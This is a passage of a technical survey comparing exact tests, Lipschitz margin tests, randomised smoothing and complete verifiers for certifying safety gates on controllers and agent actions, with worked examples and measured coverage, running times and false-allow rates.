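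| C | 0.15 | 0.933 | 0.691 | refuse |
| D | 0.05 | 0.691 | 0.309 | refuse |

Coverage is 2 of 3. The slack comes entirely from the choice of τ. At τ = 0.5 there would be no slack, and the test would also allow C. A higher threshold gives some protection against a misplaced boundary. If training had placed the flat boundary up to 0.128 too far out, the backend would still reject every point below the soundness floor.

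The formula predicts the behaviour of real gates reasonably well, even though their boundaries are not perfectly flat. Among decisions that were safe over the whole perturbation set, Delattre and colleagues found an average margin of 0.378 for those the backend allowed and 0.189 for those it refused, which fall on either side of the predicted dividing line of 0.228.

For other shapes the slack can be negative. Suppose the trained gate forbids only a band 0.002 wide, and the reading lies in the middle of it. About 0.8% of the noisy copies land in the band, so the smoothed score is 0.992. Its probit is 2.41, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.41, which is more than 1.28. The backend therefore allows an action that the trained gate forbids at the same input. The certificate is still valid, but it applies only to the smoothed gate, so the smoothed gate has to be the one that runs.

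### What a finite sample costs

The slack would remain even with unlimited samples. A finite sample adds a second loss, because p_low is usually below the true score. At σ = ε = 0.10 and τ = 0.90, the backend needs Φ⁻¹(p_low) ≥ 2.282, so p_low must be at least 0.9887.

Point B has a true score of 0.9938 and passes with unlimited samples. In a sample of 2,000, about 12 votes are unsafe. Clopper–Pearson then gives p_low = 0.9865, with a probit of 2.21. Subtracting 1 leaves 1.21, which is too low, so the backend does not certify the point. In a sample of 10,000, about 62 votes are unsafe, which is nearly the same share, but p_low rises to 0.9910 and the probit to 2.36. Subtracting 1 now leaves 1.36, which is enough.

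| Samples | Most unsafe votes that pass | Unsafe votes expected at B | B passes in | Margin at which the expected votes just pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8 | 12.4 | 13% of runs | 0.265 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 62.1 | 99% of runs | 0.241 |
| unlimited | 1.126% | 0.621% | all runs | 0.228 |

The sampling loss is therefore about 0.037 at 2,000 samples and 0.013 at 10,000. The decision at B is also random, so two identical requests with the same reading can receive different answers. This would not happen with an exact test or a Lipschitz test.

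The loss is substantial in practice. When Delattre and colleagues raised M from 2,000 to 10,000 on three sets of rules, keeping the gate and the threshold the same, coverage rose from 13–19% to 23–32%.

#### Unanimous votes

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. A gate with true score q gives M safe votes out of M with probability q^M. Solving q^M = α for q gives p_low = α^(1/M), which is below 1 for every finite M. With σ = 0.10, τ = 0.90 and α = 0.001, the limits are as follows.

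| Samples, all safe | p_low | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.99655 | 0.142 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.192 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 0.307 |

With unlimited samples, point A would have a certified radius of 0.272. With 10,000 samples, the backend can't certify a radius above 0.192 for any input. This limit rises very slowly with the number of samples, M, because the probit grows roughly as the square root of log M.

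This limit can make a backend refuse every input. In one test, Delattre and colleagues raised τ to 0.95 at ε = 0.10, and coverage fell to zero on all three sets of rules. No input could have passed, because the backend requires a p_low of at least 0.9959 at that τ, and a unanimous vote of 2,000 samples gives only 0.9955 when eight discrete states share α = 0.001.

The same limit restricts the choice of σ. Less noise reduces the slack σ·Φ⁻¹(τ) but increases the ε/σ that the backend subtracts. With 2,000 samples, τ = 0.90 and ε = 0.10, every decision fails if σ is below about 0.07. More noise avoids this but increases the slack, and the gate must still recognise safe inputs under the noise.

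Smoothing can be applied to any gate, but the resulting certificates are not always useful. A network trained without noise may give erratic outputs on noisy inputs. Developers therefore train with noise or place a denoiser in front of the gate, as the hybrid-smoothing paper does for images. Delattre and colleagues smoothed a 1-Lipschitz gate with bounded scores and could certify almost nothing, which they attribute to a mismatch between the backend and the architecture.

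### Confidence over a million decisions

The value α = 0.001 applies to each decision separately, not to all the decisions the gate makes over its lifetime. In a million decisions, up to 1,000 lower bounds can be expected to exceed the true score. If each bound fails with the full probability α, the chance of at least one failure reaches 63% after 1,000 decisions. A failed bound can produce a wrong certificate, although the true score may still be high enough for the certificate to hold.

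To keep the total at 0.001 over a million decisions, the backend can set α = 10⁻⁹ for each decision. With 2,000 samples, the test then passes only if every vote is safe, since even one unsafe vote lowers p_low too far. Point A still passes in about 94% of runs, but point B passes in only about four in a million. With 20,000 samples, B passes in more than 90% of runs. A backend that keeps its original sample size loses most of its coverage, but the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, so a long deployment is practical if the gate is fast.

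Delattre and colleagues measured this loss on financial rules, with a total error probability of 0.01. Coverage was 12% when each decision had its own α of 0.001. It fell to 3.5% when 1,000 decisions shared the total, and to 0.5% when a million did. A schedule that gave decision t a share proportional to 1/t² began with 21% coverage but ended near zero, because the early decisions used most of the total. Taking up to 8,000 samples where necessary raised coverage to between 22% and 29%, but required 4 to 16 times as much sampling.

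If a backend takes extra samples for difficult cases, checking the bound after every batch and stopping as soon as the test passes, each check adds another chance to pass by luck. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't account for this because it assumes one sample size fixed in advance. The backend must either divide α among the checks or use a bound designed for continuous monitoring.

### Controllers with several actions

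For a controller that picks one action from a list, the backend counts the votes for each action. Let p1 be the smoothed score of the leading action and p2 that of the runner-up. An error of length r can lower the first probit by r/σ and raise the second by the same amount, so the leader stays ahead within

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

Suppose a collision-avoidance controller splits its votes 45%, 20%, 15%, 12% and 8% among five advisories. The majority formula gives no radius, because no advisory has more than half the votes. The formula with two scores gives a radius of 0.36σ, or 0.036 when σ = 0.10.

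Estimating two scores makes the confidence calculation harder. The backend selects the runner-up action from the same votes that it uses for the bounds, and any action could have taken that place. The intervals for all c actions must therefore hold simultaneously, each with an error probability of α/c. According to Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, some earlier work used α/2, as if only two intervals mattered, and they give a counterexample. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the correct allocation leaves only α/1,000 per interval. They use a first sample to merge the unlikely classes into one group, then draw fresh samples and divide α by the much smaller number of groups. An ordinary gate avoids the problem because it has only one score to bound.

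### Continuous commands and the median

Many controllers return a number, such as a steering angle, so a majority vote is not a natural way to combine their noisy outputs. Median smoothing, which Chiang and co-workers introduced in 2020 for object detection, takes the median of these outputs instead. The median is preferable to the mean, which a single extreme output can shift a long way.

The theorem applies if we treat each output as a yes-or-no vote on whether the command is at most some limit b. Suppose that ε = σ and that 84.1% of the noisy commands at x are at most b. The probit of 0.841 is 1, and moving to another input in the ball lowers the probit by at most ε/σ = 1. The probit there is therefore at least 0, which means that at least half of the noisy commands are at most b, so their median is also at most b. In general, the median anywhere in the ball lies between the Φ(−ε/σ) and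 Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the noisy commands at x.

If the controller must never steer more than 10 degrees to the right, the backend only has to check that the upper percentile is at most 10 degrees. With a finite sample, it must use a higher percentile, about the 87th for M = 2,000 and α = 0.001. When a command has several components, such as steering and braking, the backend bounds each one separately, so the component medians may form a combination that the controller never proposed.

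### Controllers with more than one good answer

The median also fails when there are two good answers with a bad one between them. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) studies a quadrotor that can fly past obstacles through either of two gaps. Its stochastic controller draws its action at random from a distribution with one peak for each gap. Averaging the two peaks steers the quadrotor into the obstacle between the gaps. Trimming, which removes a fixed share of the largest and smallest outputs before averaging, does not solve the problem, since it gives the mean with no trimming and the median with maximal trimming.

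The method groups the noisy outputs into clusters, takes a trimmed average within each cluster, and picks one of these averages at random with probability proportional to its cluster's size. To certify the result, it applies the smoothing theorem to the probability of each cluster and to the probability of a box inside it. The combined certificate is a lower bound, valid for every input in the ball, on the probability that the chosen action lies in one of the boxes. A separate check must determine whether the actions in those boxes are safe.

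In the simulation that the paper describes in detail, the original controller crashed on 36 of 100 flights, compared with 41 with trimmed smoothing and 10 with clustering. Clustering therefore had about three quarters fewer crashes than trimming, although the abstract gives a 90% reduction. Clustering also did best on 200 cases from a driving simulator, where a car entered a junction if another car seemed at least 95% likely to wait. Both cars entered in 16.5% of cases with trimmed smoothing, 7.5% with the plain mean and 2.5% with clustering. Trimming may have done worst because it can discard a less common manoeuvre as an outlier.

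The theorem requires the same division of the output space into clusters for every input in the ball. The algorithm builds that division from samples around the observed input, so a controller that recomputed it at each reading would not automatically satisfy this condition. The certificate also covers the output at only one time step, and the crash figures are experimental, not certified. Smoothing over whole episodes requires a different argument.

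### Labels and numbers together

When there are too many discrete states to list, as with free text, hybrid smoothing replaces each word or label at random with some probability, adds Gaussian noise to the numbers, and counts the votes as before.

The proof again finds the worst gate by comparing how often the true and observed inputs produce each noisy copy. The factor is now the product of one term for the labels and one for the numbers. With labels alone, the factor takes only certain values, so the worst gate may have to split cases that have the same value. The Gaussian term spreads these values out, so a single threshold on the product defines the worst gate. A program finds this threshold by bisection.

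As with affine rules, separate certificates for labels and numbers do not combine into a certificate for both. Suppose a record has one label with two possible values, the noise flips the label 10% of the time, the smoothed score is 0.95, and the error in the number has length σ.

| Possible error | Lowest smoothed score |
|---|---|
| Number only | 0.74 |
| Label only | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.24 |

With a majority vote, either error alone leaves the decision unchanged, but both together change it. The worst gate allows nearly all of the 90% of copies that keep the observed label, and half of the rest. If the true label is the other one, the first group shrinks to 10% of the copies. The second group would then contribute 45%, but the numerical error reduces this to 14%.

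The hybrid-smoothing paper tested the method on 400 internet memes whose text and image LLaVA-Guard judged safe separately but unsafe together. The certificate guarantees that an attacker can't make the filter miss the meme by appending words and altering the image. On a subset of 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, image-only smoothing reached an average radius of 3.99. Hybrid smoothing reached 3.76 while also covering one appended token (a word or part of one), but it certified almost nothing for five or more tokens.

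These results depend on a very low threshold. The filter flags an input when the smoothed probability of "unsafe" exceeds 0.000046, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. This makes it easy to certify that the filter will keep flagging harmful inputs, but it also means that a few misclassified noisy copies can cause a harmless input to be flagged. A gate that certifies permission to act needs a high threshold, as in the rest of this section, and its certified radii would be smaller.

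Where a complete list is possible, it is usually better than randomly changing labels. Delattre and colleagues note that it avoids the sampling error that random changes add. They expect hybrid smoothing to do better only if the list is too long and the gate is a black box.

### Reducing the number of runs

The time needed for repeated runs depends on the size of the network. Delattre and colleagues ran a small network 18,000 times, on 2,000 noisy copies for each of nine discrete states, in about 10 milliseconds. For LLaVA-Guard, 10,000 samples took about 156 seconds per input on a modern graphics processor, and certifying several text limits as well took about 500 seconds. A faster variant of the hybrid method took 44 seconds, but its average image radius fell from 2.07 to 1.55.

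Zargarbashi and colleagues take a more radical approach to saving computation by changing the guarantee. They train no new gate, but replace the full certificate with a proxy that needs little computation, such as a rule that approves an input when the model's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a cut-off. They use a calibration set of unlabelled, representative inputs to determine how strict the cut-off must be to keep false approvals below a chosen rate. A false approval occurs when the proxy accepts an input whose prediction an attacker has changed.

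Attackers alter the inputs after calibration, so calibration must target a lower rate than the one being guaranteed. In the simplest version, the smoothing theorem gives this target. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% at radius 0.14 with σ = 0.5 requires a rate of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7%, on noisy but unaltered inputs.

| Method on ImageNet, radius 0.14 | Inputs certified | Runs for the certificate | Runs including the label |
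|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, then full smoothing if it refuses | 72.4% | 779 | 829 |

The proxy needs only one run to certify an input, but the vote that determines the label still takes 50 runs, so the total number of runs falls by a factor of 39 rather than 1,950. The combined method certifies slightly more inputs than full smoothing because it keeps the proxy's approvals of inputs that full smoothing would not certify.

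The 5% is an average over future inputs and possible calibration sets, so it does not hold for each input, and the errors could all fall on one kind of request. In a million decisions under attack, it would allow 50,000 false approvals, compared with an expected 1,000 failed bounds at α = 0.001 per decision. That may be acceptable for sorting images, but for a gate that authorises payments or movements, the proxy is better used to choose which requests get the full vote first than to approve requests itself.

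## The three methods measured on the same tasks

The slack formulas predict how much margin each backend needs, but the number of safe decisions it refuses also depends on the trained gate and on where the inputs lie. Comparing refusals therefore requires running the methods on the same tasks. In July 2026, Delattre and colleagues ran all three methods and a mixed-integer verifier on one set of authorisation rules.

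### Authorisation rules in a real rule engine

Delattre and colleagues wrote rules for finance, server monitoring and security operations. Each rule compares numbers in a record with thresholds that depend on a label, such as the record's source. They used Open Policy Agent to evaluate the rules and supply the correct answers. The perturbation set allows one wrong label and a numerical error of length up to ε = 0.10. Bounded quantities were scaled to run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.10 in one of them is a tenth of its full range, such as ten percentage points of processor load, which is large for most instruments.

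The rules are affine, so the exact test could certify them directly. For the other methods, the team trained gates on the engine's answers, as a developer would without a written rule. The Lipschitz backend used a network of orthogonal layers with a certified constant of 1. Smoothing used an ordinary multilayer network, with σ = 0.10 and τ = 0.90. The verifier gave an upper limit on what could be certified, because it certifies every decision that the trained gate keeps unchanged over the whole perturbation set.

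For every backend, the denominator of coverage is the number of decisions that the rule itself makes safe over the whole perturbation set. The ranges below span the three domains and, at ε = 0.10, more than one series of runs.

| Backend | Coverage at ε = 0.10 | Coverage at ε = 0.03 | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test of the rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | under 0.001 ms |
| Mixed-integer verifier | 1.00 | not reported | about 1,700 ms |
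| Lipschitz margin test | 0.27–0.37 | 0.41–0.54 | 7–17 ms |
| Smoothing, 10,000 samples | 0.23–0.34 | 0.43–0.52 | 46–132 ms |
| Smoothing, 2,000 samples | 0.13–0.19 | 0.40–0.47 | about 10 ms |

At ε = 0.10, the Lipschitz test and smoothing refused between 63% and 87% of the decisions that were safe to allow. The Lipschitz test clearly beat smoothing when smoothing used 2,000 samples. With 10,000 samples, the two were too close to rank, because in two of the three domains the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs.

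At ε = 0.03, both methods certify about half of the safe decisions, and the number of samples hardly matters. Smoothing now needs to certify a score of only 0.943 instead of 0.9887, which is much easier with 2,000 samples. Coverage stays far below 1 because the number of safe decisions also grows. It now includes decisions with margins between 0.03 and 0.10, which every sound backend had to refuse before. Smoothing still refuses nearly all of these because its slack is still 0.128.

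That slack comes from the choice of τ, so the table compares the Lipschitz test with only one cautious version of smoothing. With τ = 0.5, a flat boundary and 2,000 samples, smoothing would require a margin of about 0.11 instead of 0.265, but the gate would no longer protect against a misplaced boundary. On a separate set of artificial finance rules, smoothing's coverage fell from 0.68 to zero as Delattre and colleagues tightened ε and τ.

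### Settings in which smoothing certifies nothing

Smoothing can have zero coverage for several reasons. With τ = 0.95, for example, even a unanimous vote of 2,000 samples is not enough to certify a decision, as explained in the previous section. The Lipschitz test, which does not use τ, certified 36% to 51% of the safe decisions in the same series of runs.

Taking too few samples has the same effect. In one run with 800 samples, smoothing covered only 1.6% of the safe decisions. When eight discrete states share α = 0.001, a unanimous vote of 800 gives a p_low of 0.98883, barely above the required 0.98874. A single unsafe vote in any of the eight states therefore causes a refusal.

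A longer list of discrete states also reduces coverage more for smoothing than for the Lipschitz test. On these rules, the list grows from 8 states to 24 if two labels can be wrong, and to 36 if three can. Smoothing's coverage fell from 5% to zero with 24 states, while the Lipschitz gate's coverage for finance fell from 59% to 51% with 24 states and to 45% with 36. Smoothing loses more because it must also divide α among the states.

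### Where the Lipschitz test loses two thirds

The Lipschitz test refuses most of the safe decisions only because their scores are too low to prove that the gate's boundary is more than ε away. The trained gate does not misjudge these decisions, since the verifier allowed every decision that was safe under the rule (a coverage of 1.00), and a sound verifier would have to refuse an action that the gate rejected anywhere in the ball. The verifier also checked slightly more than the ball, because it replaced the ball with a flat-sided shape enclosing it. The gate's boundary is therefore more than ε away from all these inputs.

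The lost decisions could be due to either the constant or the score. If the score changed much more slowly than the certified constant permits, a tighter bound would recover them. Delattre and colleagues tried the local bound of about 0.98 mentioned earlier, but it lowers the required score by only 2%. They conclude that the decisions are lost because of the margin the gate has learned. The local bound is also an upper limit on the slope, so a tighter one could in principle recover a little more.

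A gate can have a tight constant and a correct boundary but still give scores that are too low. This happens if the score of a gate for the example rule equals the margin up to 0.08 and rises only a quarter as fast after that.

| Point | Margin | Score | Margin test (needs more than 0.10) | Lowest score in the ball | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.160 | allow | 0.135 | allow |
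| B | 0.25 | 0.1225 | allow | 0.0975 | allow |
| C | 0.15 | 0.0975 | refuse | 0.050 | allow |
| D | 0.05 | 0.050 | refuse | −0.050 | refuse |

C narrowly fails the margin test. A local bound does not help, because the ball around C extends into the region where the score changes at the full rate, so the local constant is also 1. The verifier allows C because the lowest score in the ball is positive. A developer can fix such a gate only by training it to give higher scores away from the boundary.

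This reasoning holds only if the verifier and the margin test ran on the same gate, as Delattre and colleagues say they did. The smoothing figures from that series are probably for the multilayer network, because smoothing the 1-Lipschitz gate certified almost nothing. Full coverage also does not make the gate correct. In security operations, 0.85% of the verifier's approvals were false allows caused by errors in the gate itself.

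### Why another test gives 65%

Delattre and colleagues report about 65% coverage for the Lipschitz gate in a separate test on rules from the same engine, also at ε = 0.10, which is roughly twice the figure in the table.

Both tests use the same denominator and apply the margin test to a 1-Lipschitz gate, so neither factor explains the difference. The 65% test deliberately included many inputs near the thresholds, but that should lower coverage if it has any effect. On card payments, smoothing's coverage stayed between 20% and 24% when the sampling changed in this way.

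The most likely explanation is input scaling. The runs in the table had a certified constant of 1, so they did not scale the inputs. On the finance rules, a scaling factor of 3 gave 59% coverage, and a factor of 6 gave 78% on data not used to choose it. The gain comes from better training, not from an easier test. Delattre and colleagues do not state which factor produced the 65%, so this explanation is an inference.

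If it is right, the table understates what a well-tuned Lipschitz gate can do on these rules, although large factors can cause the false allows described earlier.

### A task on which every method reaches 1.00

On the processor-load data, about 58,000 real readings from cloud servers, the exact test, the Lipschitz test and smoothing all had full coverage. The rule's basic threshold was the 70th percentile of the readings. If smoothing ran with its usual settings, it needed a margin of at least 0.228, so almost no reading can have had a margin between 0.10 and 0.228. The safe readings must have been well below the threshold, where even a looser test can certify them.

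Even a method with full coverage refuses many decisions, because coverage doesn't count those below the soundness floor. The exact test cleared 46% of all processor-load decisions and 57% of card payments, and the rest went to a reviewer. On the rules in the table, the Lipschitz test cleared only 12% to 14% of all decisions. Smoothing cleared 2% to 9% on rules based on payment and money-laundering regulations. An organisation that planned to automate most of its approvals with such a gate would be disappointed, even if every certificate were valid.

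### Running times

Delattre and colleagues measured all their times on one workstation with a server processor and a large graphics card. The exact test's time of less than a microsecond is for rules with a single threshold. Rules with up to 12 constraints took a median of 39 microseconds in plain Python, still about 200 times faster than the Lipschitz test.

The Lipschitz test is surprisingly slow. With nine discrete states, it runs its gate nine times in 7.8 milliseconds, while smoothing runs a different gate 18,000 times in 10.3 milliseconds. An ordinary learned gate takes only 0.08 milliseconds for one decision, so most of the Lipschitz test's time is probably software overhead. For example, the program may recompute the orthogonal weights at every call.

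How much these differences matter depends on the system around the gate. A software agent's language model takes about 2.5 seconds to propose an action, so only the verifier would add a noticeable delay. A robot that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per step. On this hardware, the exact test, the Lipschitz test and smoothing with 2,000 samples would fit into that time, but the verifier and smoothing with 10,000 samples would not.

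The gates in this experiment were small, and the gap in computation between the methods widens with size. Li, Xie and Li report that, for a network with l layers of w units each, computation grows in proportion to l·w² for a Lipschitz bound and S·l·w² for smoothing with S samples, but complete verification can require 2^(l·w) steps in the worst case. They also cite a proof that no verifier whose running time grows only polynomially can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete one would certify, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Such a verifier therefore loses some coverage on ReLU networks in general, although it may not on a particular network.

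### How far the figures can be trusted

All of these coverage figures come from one preprint by the team that designed the system under test. The team also wrote the rules, and the records have only a few numerical fields.

Some of the preprint's figures are also inconsistent with each other. At the same ε, σ and τ, smoothing's coverage on the engine's rules is 6.5% to 7.3% in one series of runs but 13% to 19% in the table above, and Delattre and colleagues do not explain the difference. In their comparison of running times, coverage for finance is 50% with 2,000 samples and 30% to 33% with 10,000. Taking more samples should not reduce coverage on the same task, so these two rows probably describe different tasks.

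The individual percentages are therefore a poor guide to other systems. The large gap between the exact test and the two learned methods is better supported, because it appears in every series on the engine's rules and follows from the theory. The ranking between the Lipschitz test and smoothing is less certain, because it depends on scaling, the threshold and the number of samples.

### Two methods on one segmentation network

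*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compares the Lipschitz test with smoothing on networks that label every pixel of an image, such as road or pedestrian. It measures certified pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that provably keep the correct label under any change to the image of length up to ε. Pixels on which smoothing abstains count as wrong.

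One experiment compared smoothing with the Lipschitz bound on the same 1-Lipschitz network, using pet photographs of 128 × 128 pixels and ε = 0.1. Smoothing used the best of seven noise levels for each number of samples. It needed more than 1,000 samples per image to beat the Lipschitz bound, and then took about 2,000 times as long. This resembles the authorisation experiment, in which smoothing was behind at 2,000 samples and roughly level at 10,000.

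Smoothing eventually outperforms the Lipschitz bound on this network, so the bound must miss some of the network's robustness. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues give one reason smoothing can do better. A Lipschitz radius grows only in proportion to the score, while a smoothing radius grows faster and faster as the vote approaches unanimity.

Using the same network for each method isolates the effect of the certificates, but it favours the Lipschitz test, because a developer who planned to use smoothing would not constrain the network. In an earlier comparison on street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, Massena and colleagues used a constrained network for the Lipschitz test and an unconstrained one, trained on noisy images, for smoothing.

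| ε | Method | Runs per image | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 60 | 53.5% | 60 s |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 80 | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 60 | 38.9% | 60 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 120 | 84.8% | 63 s |

With its own network, smoothing needs only 80 to 120 runs to do better, but it takes about 600 times as long. The ratio may partly reflect the implementation. Doubling the runs from 60 to 120 adds only three seconds, so smoothing probably spends most of the minute it takes on the statistical test for each pixel rather than on running the network.

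Accuracy jumps between 60 and 120 runs because of the number of pixels. Dividing the allowed error probability of 0.001 among about a million pixels leaves roughly one in a billion for each. At ε = 0.17 and σ = 0.2, a pixel needs a true vote share of more than 80%. A pixel at that limit would get 60 unanimous votes about twice in a million attempts, so 60 votes can't provide the required confidence. With 120 votes, the chance drops to about three in a trillion, which is low enough. With 60 runs, the developer has to add more noise, which lowers the required share but makes the image harder to label.

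There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, Massena and colleagues tested the Lipschitz method on the whole test set but smoothing on only 100 images, because smoothing was so slow. Second, the perturbations are tiny. An image of this size contains about 3.1 million numbers, and changing one of them by a tenth of its range reaches the limit of ε = 0.10.

The constraint also reduced ordinary accuracy. When Massena and colleagues trained for accuracy alone, the constrained network labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly and the unconstrained one 94.4%. That training left the constrained network's leads too small for useful certificates, so for the certified results they trained it to produce larger leads, which lowered its accuracy further.

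### Text, and the missing comparison on controllers

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) ranks the methods' running times in the same order for text, measuring perturbations by the number of characters an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Smoothing took one to two seconds per certificate, significantly longer than the Lipschitz method but much less time than trying every altered text.

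Comparisons of the three methods on the same robot or vehicle controller are hard to find. *CROP* (2021) combines randomised smoothing with Lipschitz bounds to certify single actions of a learned controller. It smooths the values that the controller assigns to the available actions, which gives these values a known Lipschitz constant. From this constant and the gap between the two highest values, it calculates a radius within which changes to the input don't change the chosen action. More noise lowers the constant but also narrows the gap, so the radius can shrink.

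The ACAS Xu networks would suit a full comparison. Complete verifiers already solve all the standard problems on them, so researchers could measure coverage against the true answers. To test Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing fairly, they would still have to train new versions of the networks, some 1-Lipschitz and some trained with noise.

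## Whether a certified gate follows the intended safety rule

The exact test for affine constraints checks the safety rule itself, but the other backends certify a trained or smoothed gate. If training has put that gate's boundary in the wrong place, these backends can issue valid certificates for actions that the rule forbids.

### The fidelity condition

Let g(x′) be 1 if the certified gate allows the action at x′, and 0 if it refuses. A certificate for the gate is also a certificate for the rule if, for every x′ in B(x, ε),

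g(x′) = 1 implies Safe(x′, a) = 1.

1. The gate's certificate proves that g(x′) = 1 for every x′ in the ball.
2. By the condition, Safe(x′, a) = 1 at each of these inputs.
3. The rule therefore permits the action over the whole ball, which is what a certificate for the rule requires.

The condition is one-sided, so a gate that refuses some actions the rule permits can still satisfy it, though it loses coverage. But the condition must hold at every input in the ball, including untested ones, so high average agreement between the gate and the rule is not enough.

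For Lipschitz gates, Delattre and colleagues state the condition in terms of the margin, which the gate must never overestimate. The slack δ from underestimating the margin is then never negative, and neither is the slack from a loose constant, because L_emp is at most L_cert. Every approval therefore has m > ε.

This result also follows directly from the one-way condition. If a gate never allows a forbidden input, its score is at most zero at every such input. At distance m from the nearest forbidden input, the score is at most L_cert·m, so a score above L_cert·ε requires m > ε.

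A small error in the gate's boundary can break the condition. Suppose a gate for the example rule has the score 1.06 − (0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2), which puts its boundary 0.06 outside the true one. The score's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and ε is still 0.10.

| Point | True margin | Gate's score | Verifier or Lipschitz test (needs more than 0.10) | Smoothing at τ = 0.90 (needs 0.228) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
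| A | 0.40 | 0.46 | allow | allow |
| B | 0.25 | 0.31 | allow | allow |
| C | 0.15 | 0.21 | allow | refuse |
| D | 0.05 | 0.11 | allow | refuse |

The gate classifies all four observed inputs correctly, but approving D is a false allow because the true input could be (0.71, 0.78), which the rule forbids and the gate accepts with a score of 0.01. Smoothing rejects D because its slack of 0.128 is larger than the error of 0.06. It uses no better information about the boundary, and it also rejects C, which is safe.

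### Measured false allows

Delattre and colleagues compared the methods on authorisation rules. False allows made up 0.85% of the complete verifier's approvals, and all of them were in security operations, where the rule combines several numbers. The Lipschitz test had no false allows on the same gates.

The difference comes from slack in the Lipschitz bound. A complete verifier approves every decision that the Lipschitz test approves, so any additional errors must be among the decisions that the Lipschitz test refused. A more complete backend recovers coverage, but it also approves more of the gate's own mistakes.

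Slack did not always prevent the Lipschitz gate from approving records that violated the safety rule. In a test on card payments, 8.2% of its certified approvals broke the rule somewhere in the perturbation set. Of 10,000 records, 6,032 were safe as observed but could have become unsafe through an error within the set. The Lipschitz gate approved about 90 of these (1.5%), but these errors made up a much larger share of its approvals because it approved few records overall. Smoothing and the exact test approved none of the 6,032, while an ordinary learned gate approved 99.3%.

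Delattre and colleagues attribute the 8.2% to a poor fit between the gate and the rule, and the certificates were valid for the gate. They do not say why the fit was poor, but one possible cause is an unsuitable input scale, which caused 10% false allows in another run. In their main summary of results, every certified approval obeys the rule, but the summary includes card payments only with smoothing, so someone who read only that summary would miss the problem.

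Irrelevant inputs can also reduce fidelity. In one experiment, the rule depended on only five fields in each record. A gate that read every field agreed with the rule on 93% of records with 20 fields, 85% with 50 and 74% with 100. A gate that read only the five relevant fields agreed on at least 97.5% in every case. For a controller with many sensors, choosing which inputs the gate reads may therefore matter more than choosing the backend.

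### What a measured zero means

In other tests, the Lipschitz gate had no false allows. In the test with about 65% coverage, the data are still compatible with a true false-allow rate of up to 2.2%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

The bound depends on how many approvals the test included. With n approvals and no errors, the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, has the upper end

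3.84/(n + 3.84).

A bound of 2.2% corresponds to about 170 approvals without an error. A gate with a true false-allow rate of 0.5% would pass a test of that size without an error 43% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take more than 3,800 approvals without an error. Some of the zeros that Delattre and colleagues report come from far fewer approvals. One comes from 24 certified approvals, with an upper bound of 13.8%, and another from eight, with an upper bound of 32.4%.

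This weakens one advantage of the Lipschitz test over smoothing. A Lipschitz certificate has no error probability, but it covers only the gate. Any conclusion about the safety rule also depends on a fidelity measurement, which has its own confidence level. At a rate of 2.2%, a million approvals could include 22,000 false allows, even if every Lipschitz certificate was correct.

The interval also assumes that future decisions resemble the tested ones, which can fail when the safety rule changes. When Delattre and colleagues tested gates on a threshold that was not in the training data, the ordinary gate's false-allow rate under attack rose from 1.7% to 47.5%. The certified gate still had no false allows, presumably because its slack was larger than the change in the threshold.

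A larger change could exceed the slack, so fidelity also needs checking after deployment. Delattre and colleagues tested a monitor that audits a sample of approvals and raises an alarm when errors increase. At 15 of 18 combinations of settings, the monitor detected a large change in the labels in every run. When they made the gate only slightly too permissive, the monitor detected this in 33% to 67% of runs, and only with the more sensitive alarm threshold.

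### A gate for fraud, where no rule exists

Delattre and colleagues also trained gates on card payments labelled fraudulent or legitimate, and treated the label as the safety rule. No gate that reads only the recorded fields can meet the fidelity condition here, because a thief and a cardholder can make purchases that look the same in those fields.

The trained gate separated legitimate from fraudulent payments only moderately well. Its AUC was about 0.72, which means it scores a randomly chosen legitimate payment higher than a randomly chosen fraudulent one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

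The Lipschitz gate certified 72% of the legitimate transactions but allowed 41% of the frauds under perturbation. Smoothing certified 40% of the legitimate transactions and allowed 4.4% of the frauds. An ordinary gate, set to be about as useful as a certified one, allowed about 48% of the frauds.

The 41% is consistent with the certificates working correctly. If a sound backend approves an altered record, the gate must approve every record within the perturbation set, including the original. The gate would therefore have accepted the frauds that got through even if they had not been altered. The certificate stops an attacker from exploiting small changes, but it cannot correct a wrong decision on the original record.

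#### Better knowledge or more refusals

The smoothed gate may approve far fewer frauds because it recognises fraud better, since refusing more cases at random cannot explain the difference. Random refusals that lowered the share of legitimate cases approved from 72% to 40% would have lowered the share of frauds approved from 41% to about 23%, but the smoothed gate approved only 4.4%.

However, a stricter cut-off on the same scores could explain the difference. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of legitimate payments allowed against the share of frauds allowed, across every possible cut-off. Joining the two measured points to each other and to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.72, the same as the reported AUC. A single gate could therefore have produced both results with two different cut-offs. This check is rough because the fraud rates include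 the effect of perturbations, but it gives no reason to think that smoothing made the gate better at telling fraud from legitimate payments.

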